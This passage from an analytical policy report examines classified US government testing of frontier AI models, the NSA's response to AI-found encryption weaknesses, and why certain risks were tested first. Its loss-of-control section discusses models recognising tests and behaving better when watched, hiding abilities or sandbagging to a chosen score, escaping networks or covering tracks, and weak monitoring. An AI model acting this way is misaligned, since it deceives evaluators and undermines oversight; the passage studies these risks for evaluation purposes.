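These are good reasons to hide the tasks and the exact score, but weaker reasons to hide everything else. De Mooy accepts that some of the process should stay classified. She compares AI testing with export controls on encryption, where the government published the key length that triggered the rules but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, she suggests, the government could name the kinds of hacking ability that lead to a review. She also suggests publishing the number of models reviewed each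 year and the length and outcome of each review, and giving companies written reasons and a right of appeal.

A simpler public trigger would be the amount of computing used in training, such as the 10²⁶ operations in a previous federal rule. Developers know this figure in advance, so they can plan for it. But De Mooy warns that it is a poor measure of danger, because better methods can produce a model that is good at hacking with less computing, and further training can add abilities without exceeding the threshold. She would use such a threshold only to select models for proper tests.

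Semafor published a different view, that the government had little to hide yet because methods for judging these models were still primitive. If so, the secrecy would be less sinister but also harder to justify, since an immature test needs more outside review than an established one.

### The encryption findings of December 2026

In the autumn the NSA went beyond testing models and tried to slow a line of research. Encryption protects messages, payments and passwords with mathematical problems too hard for an attacker's computer to solve. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

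VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's centre much earlier about unexpectedly fast progress. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The discovery came from the companies' own research, and none of these accounts credits the NSA's benchmark with it.

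The NSA responded by asking for a pause. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises a New York Times report based on unnamed sources, who said the agency wanted any further work left to a small team coordinating closely with it. Neither the NSA nor the companies had publicly confirmed this at the time. The headline of Wheatley (2026), *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, is worded more strongly, but the other accounts describe a request.

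The accounts also differ on whether every company had paused. VandeHei thought this was unclear, but Faisal (2026), in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*, reports that two unnamed people told Reuters all three had, with Anthropic holding back since October and Google since November. The same people said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work at AI companies, restrict what commercial users could do and let the agency see important findings first.

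A first look would intensify the conflict between the NSA's two jobs. The agency could use early warning of a weakness to protect American systems, or to read foreign messages before anyone else knew that the encryption was unsafe. It issued a public warning in early December, followed by specific guidance on moving to the newer standards. VandeHei reported that the warning came sooner than even the companies had expected, which is evidence that the agency took its defensive job seriously in this case. A clearance requirement could also leave mathematicians without clearances in the same position as companies that want to study nuclear weapon design, unable to do the work or check someone else's.

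VandeHei also wrote in his 6 December article that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He named no models, gave no dates and cited no source, not even an anonymous one. "Pulled back" might refer to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which the Commerce Department restricted publicly under export law. "Rejected" is harder to explain, because section 3 gives the government no power to refuse a release. Officials may have asked a company to hold a model back and the company may have agreed, in which case the public would have no record of the request or the reason for it.

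## Whether secret expertise made these risks the easiest to test credibly

Government testing of frontier models has concentrated on nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical and cyber risks. One explanation is that the government already employed experts in these fields, many with access to secrets, so these risks were the easiest to test credibly. Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce Secretary, hinted at this when the TRAINS Taskforce began in November 2024. In a statement released by NIST, she said the US AI Safety Institute would lead by "centralizing the top-notch national security and AI expertise that exists across government".

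The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A credible test needs a known right answer, qualified graders and a realistic picture of the attacker.
2. State agencies already had all of these for nuclear, radiological, biological and cyber threats.
3. Partnerships gave the testing institutes access to them.
4. No comparable agency existed for other risks.
5. The institutes could therefore test these risks credibly before any others.

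Several publications support parts of this argument. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early-warning system for dangerous AI abilities, urged Congress to fund evaluation staff at the US institute, partly because agencies have information companies cannot see, such as classified material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (January 2025), a draft guide for developers, warns that information about chemical and biological weapons may be "closely guarded" and that developers may lack the expertise to assess the risk.

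In the same month, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) warned in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* against overestimating the need for security clearances. The group, which included researchers from SecureBio and the British institute, thought evaluators could do much of the work on biological tests without a clearance, for example by measuring how well a model helps with ordinary laboratory problems.

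### Credible to whom

A test result is credible to people who have good reason to believe the test measured what the testers say it did. Officials with clearances, developers and outside scientists see different parts of a classified test, so they may reasonably disagree about how much to trust its result.

Cleared officials can read the questions, check the answer key and ask the specialists why an answer worried them. For these officials, secrecy can improve a test, because evaluators can ask about the step that delayed a real weapons programme and developers can't train a model on the questions. But even with full access, they may be relying on a test that hardly anyone has checked.

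Developers know their own model but may see little of the test. Anthropic receives only summary results from the NNSA, so its engineers can't tell whether the questions were well chosen. Unlike outsiders, though, they can judge the agency's specialists from working with them.

Secrecy usually makes a test less credible to outside scientists. In an invented example, a scientist thinks there is a 50% chance that a model is dangerous. A good test would pass 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, so a pass should lower her estimate to 10%. But she can't see the test, and thinks it is equally likely to be a worthless one that passes every model. For her, a dangerous model then has a 55% chance of passing and a safe model has a 95% chance, so a pass lowers her estimate only to about 37% (0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.95)).

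The agency could persuade her without publishing its questions. If a description of the method and a review by independent experts made her 90% confident that the test was good, a pass would lower her estimate to about 17%.

Independent assessors could provide that review, like those the Federation of American Scientists proposes for the NSA's benchmark. The proposal is modeled on how the US government approves cloud services.

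Companies keep secrets from outsiders too. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because publishing it might have helped competitors. But METR had kept the right to tell readers about redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The NNSA and the NSA could similarly disclose whether a conclusion rested mainly on classified evidence.

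### What expertise cannot supply

The argument omits elicitation, the work of getting a model's best performance, from its requirements for a credible test. A weapons designer who asks a model one question may learn less about it than an amateur who tries fifty. Thurnherr and colleagues treat skill with AI systems and access to the model as requirements separate from knowledge of the danger. They also note that much of the expertise and data needed to develop tests is in the private sector. A classified nuclear test therefore depended on Anthropic's cooperation as well as the NNSA's secrets.

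A realistic picture of the attacker is also harder to get than the argument implies. NIST warns that organisations may be unable to reproduce an attacker's resources, time and niche expertise, and that a realistic imitation could be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. Intelligence reports could help with the resources and expertise, but an agency still can't ethically ask novices to make a nerve agent to find out whether a model helps them.

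Even a correct answer key may not show what a score means. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a benchmark is a claim about measurement, so its makers should specify what it measures and what it does not. A model that can describe a nerve agent might not be able to propose a workable way to make one. A chemist with a security clearance can grade answers on both tasks, but still needs evidence about how the score relates to a real attack.

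Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), based on the group's work with governments, institutes and developers, raised the concern that policymakers and industry overestimated how many high-quality safety tests existed and underestimated how long they took to build. If so, government experts could not quickly turn their knowledge into a test.

There is little public evidence that the institutes gained access to secret knowledge, though the partnerships may have provided it in secret. Nobody has published an example of classified knowledge improving one of the institutes' own tests. The clearest public beneficiary was Anthropic, which began testing Claude directly with the NNSA before TRAINS existed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design of a simulated network, but it may not have used any secrets to do so.

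### How the fields compare

The argument fits some fields much better than others.

| Field | Who has the expertise | Does the law bar private tests? | Is there a known right answer? | Quality of public substitutes | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Government weapons laboratories | Yes, for detailed weapon design | Yes, but it is secret | Poor | Scores for Anthropic's classifier and Amazon's smuggling study, but no NNSA findings |
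| Radiological weapons | Government laboratories, hospitals, industry and universities | Mostly no | Yes for the physics, but not for a whole attack | Potentially good, but few exist | Amazon's study of attack plans |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Universities, companies and defence laboratories | Mostly no | Yes for many laboratory steps, but not for a whole attack | Good for knowledge, fair for practical skill | Many company results, several open trials and some government results |
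| Hacking | Security companies and intelligence agencies | No, if testers attack their own systems | Yes, because the attack works or fails | Very good | Detailed British results, some from CAISI and none from the NSA's benchmark |

Secret expertise matters most for nuclear weapons, because a company cannot lawfully write an answer key for questions about designing them. Public tests leave a large gap. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) has a chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but none of its main automated tests is about nuclear weapons. Those tests include 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions from a public benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. According to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), the benchmark's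 makers removed sensitive information before releasing it.

There is one public nuclear benchmark, and it covers policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 151 scenarios about escalation, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. How often the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in a crisis depended on which state they were advising and, for some models, on how the question was framed. Experts in international relations could write these scenarios because the questions were about what a state should do, not how a weapon works, which also means the benchmark can't replace a test of weapon design.

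Secret expertise therefore made nuclear testing possible, but hardly easy. The NNSA and Anthropic needed a top secret computing environment and about a year of red teaming before they began work on a safeguard. Cleared officials may have good reason to trust the findings, but outside scientists have almost nothing to examine.

The state's advantage also comes partly from its own secrecy. If weapon designs were public, companies could write the test questions themselves. Few people would want the designs published, but their secrecy is much of the reason companies needed the agencies' expertise.

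The argument is weak for radiological weapons. Much of the relevant physics is open, and the most detailed public test came from Amazon and a consultancy. The Energy Department probably tests nuclear and radiological risks together because it is responsible for both, not because both depend equally on secrets. This is an inference from the department's duties, and no official has confirmed it.

**Biological and chemical weapons.** Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies develop tests of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because the work could involve classified information and needs deep access to the model. For tests of whether a model helps someone use public information, they propose funding several outside groups and perhaps requiring companies to build tests too.

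The open trials since 2025 mostly support that division, because they produced credible evidence about many laboratory skills without classified help.

The argument is weakest for hacking, even though intelligence agencies have enormous expertise in it. In many tests, a computer can grade the result by checking whether the model retrieved a hidden file or ran its own program on the target. Evaluators don't need a secret answer key, or even to know in advance how the model will attack. Security companies also know a lot about attackers because they investigate real break-ins.

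Thurnherr and colleagues likewise point out that cybersecurity expertise exists inside and outside government, and that much of the information needed for these tests is unclassified. Consistent with their view, the British institute began testing models' hacking ability in 2023, more than two years before the NSA's classified benchmark was due.

Outside scientists have the least evidence about nuclear weapons, where secret expertise matters most, and the most about hacking, where it matters least. This is almost the reverse of what the argument predicts.

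### Other reasons for choosing these risks

Governments may have chosen these risks for reasons other than expertise. AI companies had named most of them before the known partnerships began. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, used bioweapons as an example of catastrophic misuse. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework followed in December and tracked hacking, persuasion, models acting on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024.

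The risks that companies chose to focus on also don't closely match the areas where the government has secret expertise. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a comparison of company policies, notes that Google described the danger from these weapons entirely in terms of biological attacks. Google may have focused on biology because it considered such attacks the greatest threat, because it could test for them without classified help, or both.

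Officials already feared the same dangers. In October 2023 Biden's Executive Order 14110 defined a class of AI models that could pose serious risks to security or public health. The definition, as quoted by NIST, gives three examples of dangerous abilities: helping non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. In June 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, presented a plan with an "initial focus" on abilities that could threaten national security, according to slides from NIST (2024). This was five months before TRAINS but after the NNSA had begun testing Claude.

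These dates show that the partnerships did not create the priorities. Expertise could still have shaped them, because government specialists may have advised the people who wrote the order. Fear and expertise are also hard to separate, since governments built nuclear and cyber agencies partly because they feared attacks.

Another possible reason is that misuse is easier to measure than a model's own aims. An evaluator can ask a model to find a software flaw and check the answer, but can't ask whether it would deceive its developer and trust the answer. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that Anthropic's safety policy had so far come into force mainly for serious misuse by people. The report was practice for rules that might apply later. This is consistent with companies starting with what they could measure, though they may also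 have expected misuse to become dangerous sooner.

Comparing more risks helps separate these explanations. The table compares the 2023 definition with the classified tests that Biden assigned a year later. Its judgements about expertise are inferences from what each agency does.

| Risk | Named in the October 2023 definition | Agency with relevant secret expertise | Classified tests in the October 2024 memorandum |
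|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Planned, with no date for the first test |
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evading human control | Yes | None known | No |
| Conventional weapons | No | Yes | No |
| Persuasion | No | Some | No |

Conventional weapons are a problem for the argument, because expertise was evidently not enough to make them an early priority. The Defense Department has secret data on missiles, explosives and guidance systems, people qualified to judge a model's answers, and intelligence on other countries' weapons. Yet the memorandum did not assign anyone to test whether models could help with such weapons. TRAINS later listed conventional military capabilities among its subjects but has not published any findings.

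Official concern about a risk did not guarantee classified testing either. Biden's order named the evasion of human control as a danger, but his memorandum assigned only unclassified tests of models acting on their own. The risks assigned classified tests were ones that officials had named as dangers and on which an agency had secret expertise. Six risks are too few to prove that both conditions were necessary, and the memorandum's classified annex could contain assignments that change the pattern.

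The June 2026 policy change is better evidence that fear played a role. The NNSA presumably knew at least as much about nuclear weapons as it had in 2024, but Trump's new memorandum did not mention testing models for nuclear risks. Hacking, meanwhile, received a classified benchmark and a deadline soon after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials. Expertise cannot easily explain this shift, because the agencies' knowledge had changed much less than the government's priorities.

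### Persuasion

Researchers can measure persuasion, by contrast, without secrets, though it is also a form of misuse. They can ask people for their opinions, let some of them talk to a model and then ask again. If risks had been tested in order of how easy they were to score, persuasion might have been among the first.

Deciding how much influence should count as dangerous is much harder than recognising a working attack on a computer as a threat. Advertisers and political campaigns legally change people's minds, and honest experts may disagree about when a model has gone too far.

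At least one agency had relevant expertise in another risk, contrary to the argument that none did. US intelligence opened a centre on foreign influence operations in 2022, and its analysts could probably have helped evaluators imitate a foreign propaganda campaign. Politics may have mattered more than expertise. British ministers did not want their institute to focus on freedom of speech, and Lutnick complained that national security had been used to justify censorship. Officials might have avoided tests of persuasion even if they had known how to run them.

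### Loss of control

A model that pursues its own aims presents a different problem, because nobody has a complete list of those aims to check results against. Evaluators have to infer them from behaviour, and a model might behave better when it recognises a test.

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that this danger is low based on several claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been noticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment. Misalignment means that a model's aims or behaviour differ from what its developers intended. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

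METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions, which makes the criticism more credible.

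Classified expertise would probably help only in limited ways. The NSA could test whether a model can escape from a closed network or cover its tracks, since NSA staff know how skilled human intruders do both. Counterintelligence officers might also suggest ways to catch a model that behaves well only when watched. But people and AI models may deceive in very different ways, so methods for catching spies would need testing before anyone relied on them.

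The most useful missing evidence is more likely to be inside the companies. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that the company withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Evaluators would probably learn more from records of how a model was trained, access to its internal workings and logs of its behaviour than from intelligence files.

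Outside evaluators can get some of this access without a secret agency. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the danger from AI agents that companies use internally, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Researchers can also create a partial answer key by deliberately training a model to misbehave in a hidden way, then seeing whether other researchers can discover the problem. Anthropic uses evidence from deliberately flawed training in its risk report. These exercises don't require weapons secrets, though a model trained to deceive may be easier to catch than one that became deceptive by accident.

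This problem could eventually undermine the classified tests too. Thurnherr and colleagues cite research showing that developers can train or prompt models to hide particular abilities and to aim for a chosen score. If a model did this without instructions, it could fail the NNSA's questions despite being able to answer them. The NNSA's specialists could recognise a correct answer about weapon design, but that would not help if the model never gave one. As models get better at recognising tests, a credible result on weapons will increasingly depend on evidence that the model is performing as well as it can.

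### Evidence that could settle the question

Records of how officials wrote the 2024 memorandum would help explain their choices. If they began by asking each agency what it could test, expertise probably shaped the list. They may instead have listed the worst disasters they could imagine and then looked for agencies to help, which would mean they chose the risks out of fear before considering expertise. Earlier drafts might also show whether they considered persuasion or conventional weapons and dropped them because nobody knew how to score the results.

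A paired experiment could show whether classified information improves the tests. A team with security clearances and a team without them could test the same ten models, with similar computing budgets and equally skilled AI engineers. The cleared team could use classified questions, while the other team could use only public information. Neither team would see the other's scores until both had decided which models were dangerous.

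If the two teams nearly always agreed, secret expertise would add little. If they disagreed, reviewers would need to check a sample of answers to see whether the cleared team had found real dangers or was just more cautious. The agencies could publish how often the teams agreed without revealing any questions. Based on existing evidence, the difference would probably be small for hacking, larger for some biological threats and largest for nuclear weapon design.
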